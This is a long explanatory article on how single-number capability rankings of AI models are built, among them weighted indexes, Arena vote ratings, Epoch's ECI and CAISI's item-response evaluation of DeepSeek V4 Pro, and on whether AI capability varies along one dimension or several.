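# Single-scale capability rankings of AI systems and what they conceal

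## What is a single-scale ranking of AI systems, and who relies on one?

A single-scale ranking orders AI systems from less to more capable on one scale. A system's place may be given as a score, a rating, a number of months behind the leader or a named level. Most of the ranked systems are language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Buyers, developers, journalists and governments use these rankings, which often conflict.

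Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good example. On 9 November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, ranked it first of 74 models in its price range, with 65 points on the company's Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Eight days later the model still led the index, but it came third on the company's robotics test with 75 points, behind two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra (79) and GPT-6.2 Sol (78), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In the week of 23 to 29 November, Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1502 points on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. The Arena figures come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart on the Chinese technology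 news site IT之家, which also lists Fable 5.2 first in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages.

Some of these differences are noise. Only six points separate fifth place from tenth on the general Arena list, while the margins of error range from three to eight points either way. IT之家 notes that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503 points in the previous week's edition, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and losing one point moved it to eighth.

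### Four forms of ranking

The Intelligence Index is a *composite index*, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, gives knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning a quarter of the weight each. One of its coding benchmarks grades a software change by whether the software's maintainer would accept it.

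The research institute Epoch AI publishes another, more ambitious composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is meant to capture a broad underlying ability that is useful across many tasks. Statisticians call such an ability latent because nobody observes it directly, and researchers infer it from which tasks a system solves. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks by fitting a statistical model to the results of many AI systems, instead of setting the weights by hand.

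Arena's number is a rating based on head-to-head votes. Users see two unlabelled outputs for the same prompt and choose one, and the platform converts millions of these choices into ratings like those used for chess players (TechCentral, 2026). By early July 2026, Arena's text list rested on 7.15 million votes across 369 models. The weakness of this method is that people vote for answers they like, which may be wrong.

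A ranking can also give a *lag*, the time between a leading system reaching a score and another system or group reaching it. Lags are usually measured from the frontier, the most capable systems at a given date by the chosen measure. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model seven points behind the leader is about six months behind. Analysts can apply the same arithmetic to groups such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points below the leader, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Converting those 12 points into months would require knowing when the leaders passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the same version of the index.

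The last form is the *tier*, a band on a capability scale to which a company or a law attaches rules. OpenAI gives its models a separate tier for each type of danger. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reach "Critical" for cybersecurity and the lower "High" tier for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reaches "High" for AI self-improvement. Models in the same tier may still differ widely in capability, and a small difference near a threshold can put two models in different tiers.

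All four forms leave some doubt about what exactly is being ranked. Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5.2 under a second name, Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as trained refusals and filters around it. A deployment is the model together with its safeguards, its tools and the people who have access to it. Fable and Mythos are one model in two deployments, and a ranking of models by capability has no obvious way to show the difference.

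### Order and distance

The finishing order of a race is an *ordinal* scale. It records who finished ahead of whom, but the runner in second place may be a metre or a whole lap behind. Celsius temperature is an *interval* scale, because the step from 5 to 10 degrees is the same increase in temperature as the step from 20 to 25. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

Tiers are ordinal. "Critical" is above "High", but the labels don't show how far above. Arena ratings do show how far apart two models are, but only in voter preference. The gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other.

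Epoch AI makes the stronger claim for its index, that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The zero point is also arbitrary here, because Epoch fixed the scale by giving an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 points and GPT-5 150. It therefore makes no sense to call a model with 160 points "7% more capable" than one with 150.

Even if the claim holds, equal gains on the index need not mean equal gains in other things people care about. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Five points might then take one model from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks and another from eight hours to sixteen. These gains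 are equal on the index, but an employer who needs a full day's work done may well not see them as equal progress.

A model's rank also doesn't show whether it meets a given standard. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

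### Who uses rankings, and for what

Buyers are the most obvious audience. The home page of the index, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, offers to help visitors choose a model and a provider. In July 2026, TechCentral built a buyers' guide from public rankings, and the leaders differed by task. Anthropic's models led for everyday chat, office work and writing. An OpenAI model led for coding and a Google model for expert exam questions, but the guide treats both leads as statistical ties. For chat, the guide advised readers to look at price, because the top ten models were within about 30 rating points of each other and Google's model cost a fraction of what Anthropic's did.

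Price matters when interpreting a first-place ranking. Fable 5.2 scored 65 points at its highest effort setting, where Artificial Analysis measured an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. It was the most expensive of the 73 models in the cost comparison. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one setting lower, Fable 5.2 loses its lead and ties at 62.

Developers use rank to announce their products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, introduced an earlier model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its makers and users intend). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* placed it eighth of 202 in its class on the Intelligence Index that day. That rank may make the model look worse than it was, because Artificial Analysis lists a model's effort settings as separate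 entries and several of the higher places may belong to one rival. Even so, "most intelligent" was true only on some measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November, it included the Intelligence Index among its charts, even though its model came second there. thezvi notes that on most of the charts OpenAI's models reached a given score at a much lower price than Anthropic's, which is the comparison OpenAI would want customers to make.

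Investors read these rankings, and so does the press, which uses them to report which model leads and when the lead changed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that "the frontier changed hands again this week" when Fable 5.2 arrived, based on its five-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon. *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*, in the Austrian newspaper Heute, described the model as storming to the top and linked the timing to Anthropic's plan to go public at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion.

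Governments want to know how their country's developers compare with those of other countries, and the simplest method is to compare the best-placed model from each. Chinese news coverage already does this, and the result depends on the list. In late November 2026, IT之家 reported that the highest Chinese entry on Arena's general list was Kimi K3, in 22nd place, while on the web-page list it was Qwen4 Max, in ninth. A third model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best from mainland China among the 19 models that SuperCLUE tested that month, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). In video generation, by contrast, TechCentral found in July that Chinese developers held all four top places on one of the main lists, so an official who asks which country is ahead in "AI" first has to decide what the word covers.

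### The practical case for one number

The best argument for a single scale is that individual benchmarks become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that all score close to 100% or all score near zero. Epoch AI gives this as the reason for its index. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no informative test in common, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks can place them on the same scale.

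A single ranking also helps readers compare models. Each developer publishes a table of results from tests it has chosen, and few people can remember twenty scores for each of ten models. A common index gives developers less control over which tests count. Epoch adds results from its own test runs and from independent leaderboards because these appear even when they make the developer look bad, though it concedes that a company can still train its models towards well-known benchmarks.

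A firm that will pay for one AI model has to rank it above the others. Without a published ranking, the firm will make its own, probably with less care. A public ranking is therefore useful, but only as a substitute for one based on the firm's own work and budget. How good a substitute it is depends on how closely performance on one kind of task correlates with performance on others.

A continuous scale also makes it possible to count changes of leader, which separate benchmarks would hide. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until about June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, or about seven times a year, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to a count by Epoch's Jaeho Lee in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

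Some of those changes in first place may not have been real. OpenAI's o1 held the lead for just over three months, the second-longest stretch, before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, with a 90% range from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an overlapping range from 142.6 to 147.3. The frontier's long-term rise is far larger than these uncertainties, but which system is best in a given month is often hard to determine.

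### The comparison with human IQ

Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure something general behind many separate skills. The website AI IQ, created by the engineer Ryan Shea, gives each model an IQ score. According to VentureBeat (2026), the site sorts 12 benchmarks into four categories (abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning), converts each score into an implied IQ using a curve that Shea calibrated by hand, and averages the results for the four categories. In May 2026 it gave GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136, the highest of more than 50 models.

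Some users liked having a chart they could read at a glance. Critics answered that models are too "jagged" for such a chart, because a system may handle graduate physics and then fail to read a clock. Others complained that nobody could check Shea's curves because he had not published the data and exact transformations used to make them. The IQ metaphor is also imperfect, because a person's IQ is a position among other people who took the same test, while a model's score of 136 is not based on such a population. A rival project that gives models a Mensa puzzle test put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 141, while AI IQ put it near 131.

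VentureBeat concluded that AI IQ is flawed but that dozens of incompatible tables are worse. Whether that is right, for AI IQ or for the more careful indexes, depends on whether a single scale fits the data, what it assumes about progress, and which value judgements it contains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on Epoch's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. It is not obvious whether a reversal of that size is a detail or a serious objection. Saying that one developer is six months behind another assumes that both are progressing along the same path. The weights in an index are value judgements, since test results could not have told Artificial Analysis to make coding 25% of intelligence and not inventing false answers 5%.

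## How is a single capability score calculated?

Artificial Analysis averages benchmark results using weights it sets by hand, and Arena turns people's votes into ratings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each estimate the capability of AI systems and the difficulty of the tests in one calculation. These methods need different data, and a ten-point gap means something different in each.

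### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The index score is a weighted average of the system's benchmark scores, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose an index has four equally weighted parts, like the Intelligence Index. A system that scores 80 in knowledge work, 60 in coding, 70 in science and 50 in general knowledge gets 20 + 15 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 65.

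Anyone can check the average by hand, and adding a new system to the list doesn't change the existing scores. But the method needs a score for every system on every benchmark. If nobody had run the general knowledge test on the system above, its average would rise to 70, because the missing score was its lowest.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking. If all systems score between 90 and 92 in science and between 20 and 80 in coding, the coding scores will determine almost the whole order. A rise from 94% to 99% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 55%, although the first removes five-sixths of the remaining errors.

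### Ratings from pairwise votes

Arena has votes instead of test scores to work with. The standard way to turn votes into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that system i beats system j depends only on the difference between their ratings, Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess. It means that a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated system ten-to-one odds of winning. (The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 75% chance is odds of three to one.) A 30-point lead gives odds of 10^(30/400), or about 1.19 to one, so the higher-rated system wins about 54% of comparisons (1.19/2.19).

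In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's general list, only 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2 in eighth. If Arena's ratings follow the usual 400-point scale, voters would prefer Fable 5.2 in about 46% of comparisons between the two.

Elo, the system that chess federations use, applies the same formula one game at a time. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. If a game can move a rating by at most 10 points, a favourite with a 54% chance gains 4.6 points by winning and loses 5.4 by losing. Updating after each game suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years. A given version of an AI model normally stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once, so that their order has no effect.

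Two systems can be rated on the same scale without being compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. But separating systems with close ratings takes many votes. Distinguishing a true 54% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 600 direct votes between the two systems, though votes against shared opponents also help.

The formula also determines how often A should beat C from A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. If both rates are 60%, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C about 69% of the time. But voters could prefer A to B for its style, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, and no set of ratings can represent that cycle.

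### Estimating capability and difficulty together

Averages can mislead when systems have taken different tests. Suppose system X solves 60% of a set of hard tasks, and system Y solves 80% of a set of easy ones. Y has the higher average. But a third system, Z, solves 60% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones. X does as well as Z on the hard tasks, and Y does worse than Z on the easy ones, so X is probably more capable than Y.

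Item response theory (IRT) makes this kind of comparison for all systems and tasks at once. It comes from school testing, where pupils may sit different versions of an exam. CAISI uses its simplest form, the one-parameter model, which has one number for each system and one for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the system solves the task, θ (theta) is the system's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, using the formula σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. A system whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One unit more capability raises the chance to 73%, two units raise it to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

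θ and δ can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them from a table with a row for each system, a column for each task, and a pass or fail in each cell. It searches for the values that would make the recorded results most likely. Some cells can be empty, as long as enough systems have attempted the same tasks.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of one of the competitors, and a system "beats" the task by solving it. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that chess puzzles have Elo scores, just as players do. CAISI can therefore report θ as an Elo rating even though the systems it evaluated never competed against each other. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation of a Chinese model, 400 more points again make the odds of solving a task ten times as high, so one unit of θ is about 174 points.

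The one-parameter model is closely related to the plain average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, lists the "sufficiency of sum scores" among the reasons for the model's special status. This means that if all systems attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks a system solves is enough to estimate its capability. Two systems that each solve 60 of 100 tasks get the same θ, even if one solved the 20 hardest and the other solved none of those. If the evaluator gives some tasks more weight, the weighted total replaces the count. So with a complete table, IRT ranks systems in the same order as an average with the same weights. IRT adds a way to handle gaps in the table, a margin of error, and a unit with a meaning.

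The margin of error in a capability score depends on the number of tasks. NIST, a standards institute, reports a larger margin for the cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 than for other models, because that estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in a NIST publication that explicit statistical models make AI benchmarking more accurate and reliable, partly because they estimate how difficult each item is.

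It is less clear whether methods from school testing work well for AI systems. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods assume. One difference is the number of test-takers. A national exam has thousands of pupils, while CAISI's fit for DeepSeek V4 Pro had 35 models.

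### The Epoch Capabilities Index

IRT in its usual form needs to know which tasks each system solved, and many developers publish only an average per benchmark. Epoch's index works with these averages:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the predicted score rises with capability. The predicted score is 50% when C equals D. A benchmark's slope is steeper when its tasks are closer in difficulty.

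Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the index, estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5-high (OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high effort setting) and 2.26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Take an invented benchmark with D = 2.4 and α = 4:

- GPT-5-high: 4 × (2.65 − 2.4) = 1.00, and σ(1.00) is about 73%.
- Claude Opus 4: 4 × (2.26 − 2.4) = −0.56, and σ(−0.56) is about 36%.

On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 1.4, the same two models would score about 99% and 97%. With a difficulty of 4, both would score below 1%. The gap in capability is 0.39 in all three cases, but only the first benchmark produces clearly different scores. A shallow slope also brings the scores closer together. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2.4, they would be 56% and 47%.

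Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the index's scale, 145.4. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 points to 59% for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. A good result on ARC-AGI is therefore more informative about models in this range, but the benchmark is useful for a shorter time, because a model needs to gain only about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 points on WeirdML.

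Three mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data show how overlapping benchmarks link models from different years. In 2023, the small model Mistral 7B scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%. GPT-4 scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems on which GPT-5 scored 87% two years later. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath. GPT-4 links Mistral 7B to GPT-5 because it was tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. If no model had been tested on both, scores from these three tests could not have shown how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is than GSM8K.

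Ho and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of working with averages. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, the benchmark would have about twice as much influence, even though every system's answers were the same. They suggest using results for individual questions as a promising next step. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the curve is so flat that a hard benchmark looks much like an extremely hard one.

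### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

C and D enter the formula only as a difference. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores the same, so no amount of data can determine where zero is. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every slope by ten leaves α(C − D) unchanged.

Researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They report that using a different benchmark made little difference to the estimates. The published index instead sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

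In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5-high has 2.65. The conversion turns this difference of 0.84 units into 20 points, so one unit becomes about 24 points. Claude Opus 4 moves from 2.26 to about 141, close to the 139.9 points Epoch AI lists for it in an early edition of the index. The invented benchmark's difficulty moves from 2.4 to about 144 and its slope shrinks from 4 to about 0.17, so the formula still predicts 73% for GPT-5.

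A point on ECI is harder to explain than a point on a vote rating. The forum post *General capability* argues that an Elo rating has a real unit because a gap between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning, though that chance only describes who beats whom. The size of a step on ECI depends instead on the assumptions of the statistical model. This seems right, because the shape of the curve Epoch chose determines which steps on the index are equal.

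### Why old scores move

A weighted average for an old model changes only if someone changes the tests or the weights, but an ECI score can change even if nobody modifies or retests the model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all scores come from one joint fit, which Epoch repeats as new results arrive. If several new models of otherwise modest ability do well on a benchmark that looked very hard, the estimate of its difficulty falls, which lowers the scores of older models that had scored high because of that benchmark.

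For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 points in the early edition, 146.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 147.1 in another Epoch AI table. The total change of 2.8 points equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Between the first two editions, xAI's Grok 4 rose from 145.9 to 147.4, and its lead over o3 shrank from 1.7 points to 0.7.

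The last of the three tables gives o3 a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5, which doesn't include o3's earlier score. The range covers only the uncertainty that remains once Epoch has chosen its data and method, and both changed between the two scores. The paper used least squares, which picks the values with the smallest total of squared errors. Epoch now uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average of that range as the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because their scores are set by definition.

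### How well the formula fits

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

The researchers estimated 253 numbers from those 1,324 scores, or about one for every five. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores, and its predictions typically miss by about ten percentage points. The fit is a little looser for individual benchmarks. On average, the formula accounts for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% did as well as the S-shaped curve (87%), so the data give no strong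 reason to prefer the curve.

These are good results for such a simple formula, but they are less impressive for ordering the best models, which is what most readers of rankings want to do. The well-known models that the paper lists as examples range from Claude 2.0, at 1.40, to GPT-5-high, at 2.65, and almost any sensible method would put GPT-5 above Claude 2.0. The ten best models are within about 0.2 units of one another. On the invented benchmark above, 0.2 units make a difference of at most 20 percentage points, only twice the typical miss, so ordering such models with any confidence requires results from many benchmarks.

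Models with nearly the same index can also have quite different benchmark scores. In the early edition of the index, Alibaba's Qwen-14B has 113.4 points and its Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 113.6, but the first scored 61% on GSM8K and the second 84%.

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can cleanly capture capability, but they acknowledge that this "is of course not the case". They chose this assumption because it was the simplest option and almost nobody had yet tried to combine such different benchmarks. They think the results justify the choice, since a model's capability score still predicts its benchmark scores well.

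### A worked case: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results on 1 May. In its own report, DeepSeek had placed the model roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains. It weighted the domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose tests after seeing which models did well on them. Two of the benchmarks were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the tasks. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, a private benchmark built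 by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check this setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On agent tests, where models use tools over many steps, it gave all models the same software and budget.

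| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
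| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| | **Rating (95% margin)** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

A plain average could not have handled two gaps in the table well. GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, has no score on ARC-AGI-2, where technical problems affected its run. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% in cybersecurity with IRT from only some of the tasks. For the three models with a figure in every row, an average with CAISI's weights gives the same order as the ratings, with GPT-5.5 at 83, Opus 4.6 at 71 and DeepSeek at 63.

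The ratings make the distances between models easier to interpret because a difference in ratings converts to a ratio of odds. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek, and 10^(199/400) is about 3.1, so its odds of solving any given task are about 3.1 times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 76% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a harder task 10% of the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 26% of the time. On an easy task, the success rates would be 90% for DeepSeek and about 97% for Opus 4.6.

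If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true gap is probably between 160 and 238 points, so the 76% figure is probably between 72% and 80%. Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead on this scale. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini is smaller than its margin of error, and CAISI describes the two as similar.

The factor of 3.1 applies to the odds of solving a single task. The average scores in the table show smaller differences, and even on ARC-AGI-2, 63% against 46% only doubles the odds. This is mainly because most benchmarks include many tasks that both systems nearly always solve or nearly always fail, which brings the two averages closer together.

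Most of DeepSeek's deficit comes from three benchmarks. It is 14 points behind Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The two models are within five points of each other on the other six benchmarks, and DeepSeek leads on four of them, including all three in mathematics.

### One order of difficulty for every system

The one-parameter model cannot produce such a pattern. If θ is higher for Opus 4.6 than for DeepSeek, then θ − δ is higher on every task, whatever its difficulty. Under this model, Opus 4.6 must have the better chance on every mathematics problem and every hacking challenge, so any lead for DeepSeek must be luck. Luck is a plausible explanation for some of the results. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, so a lead of one percentage point is about half a problem. The five-point lead on OTIS-AIME-2025 is harder to attribute to luck, because CAISI later put the standard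 error of DeepSeek's score there at 1.2 points.

If one task has a lower δ than another, it must also be easier for every system, so all systems share a single order of task difficulty. Epoch's slopes relax this a little by letting the order change with capability. A model with 140 points should do better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, but the reverse should hold at 150 points. Two models with the same C must still have the same expected score on every benchmark, and a model with a higher C must have a higher expected score on all of them.

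People and AI models don't fit this pattern. As *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on questions like those in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The formula can't represent this, because it requires whichever has the higher capability to score higher on both benchmarks.

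## Do AI systems differ along one dimension or several?

A single number can summarize a table of benchmark scores if the systems that do well on one test also do well on the others. The number would be nearly useless if readers could infer nothing about a system's programming ability from its mathematics score. Psychologists developed methods to measure where a table lies between these extremes while debating human intelligence tests, and researchers began applying those methods to language models in 2023.

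### How to count the dimensions of a table

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, then rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the scores spread). A table with twelve benchmarks then has a total variance of 12 to explain.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that spreads the systems out the most, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that spreads them out the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. If the first eigenvalue is 9 in a table with twelve benchmarks, one number per system accounts for 75% of the variance.

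This share depends mainly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. If every pair of p benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If every pair of twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 82% of the variance in standardized scores. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, it explains 8%, which is one benchmark's share of the total. With only four benchmarks, it explains at least 25% even when they are uncorrelated, so percentages from small and large tables are not comparable.

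*Factor analysis* is a close relative that separates what benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. With one factor, the formula is

zⱼ = λⱼf + εⱼ

Here zⱼ is a system's rescaled score on benchmark j, and f is the system's level on the factor. The *loading* λⱼ (lambda) is how strongly the benchmark is linked to the factor, and εⱼ (epsilon) is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including luck. If one factor explains everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the actual correlation is 0.85, the two benchmarks have something else in common, and explaining the table of scores may require a second factor.

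### The case for one dimension

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test results.

A single factor usually explains more of the variance in test scores among AI systems than among people, so by this measure a single scale suits AI systems better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. It found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used later results from the same company and found that the first component accounted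 for 79.4%. An older study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) covered 591 models and twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

Some of the correlation between benchmark scores could reflect progress over time, since newer models are better at almost everything. To check, Krakauer took the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored better than expected for their release date on one test still tended to do so on the rest.

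A single number also predicts results left out of its calculation. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, one at a time, and a plain average of the other eleven benchmark scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out scores. A buyer who knows only a model's average can therefore make a decent guess at its score on a similar, untried test.

### General ability or size?

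If someone tested children aged 5 to 18 on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, all three results would correlate strongly, because older children do better at each. That wouldn't show that a single ability lies behind arithmetic and jumping. Leaderboards similarly mix small models with huge ones.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines whether tests of language models measure the abilities they claim to measure. The study used public leaderboard results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher on this factor, and size alone accounted for 47% of the variation in it. Kearns concludes that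 the apparent general ability is a proxy for size.

Kearns then built a model that included size explicitly and stretched out the scores near the top and bottom of the range, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The model no longer had a dominant factor. The largest factor's share of the shared variance fell from 72% to 41%, and the next two factors had 36% and 14%. Most of this change seems to come from the stretching, because the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, when Kearns stretched the scores without including size. The result may therefore be weaker evidence against a single dimension than it appears. Zhu first attributed the fall to correcting for size, but later called that reading mistaken.

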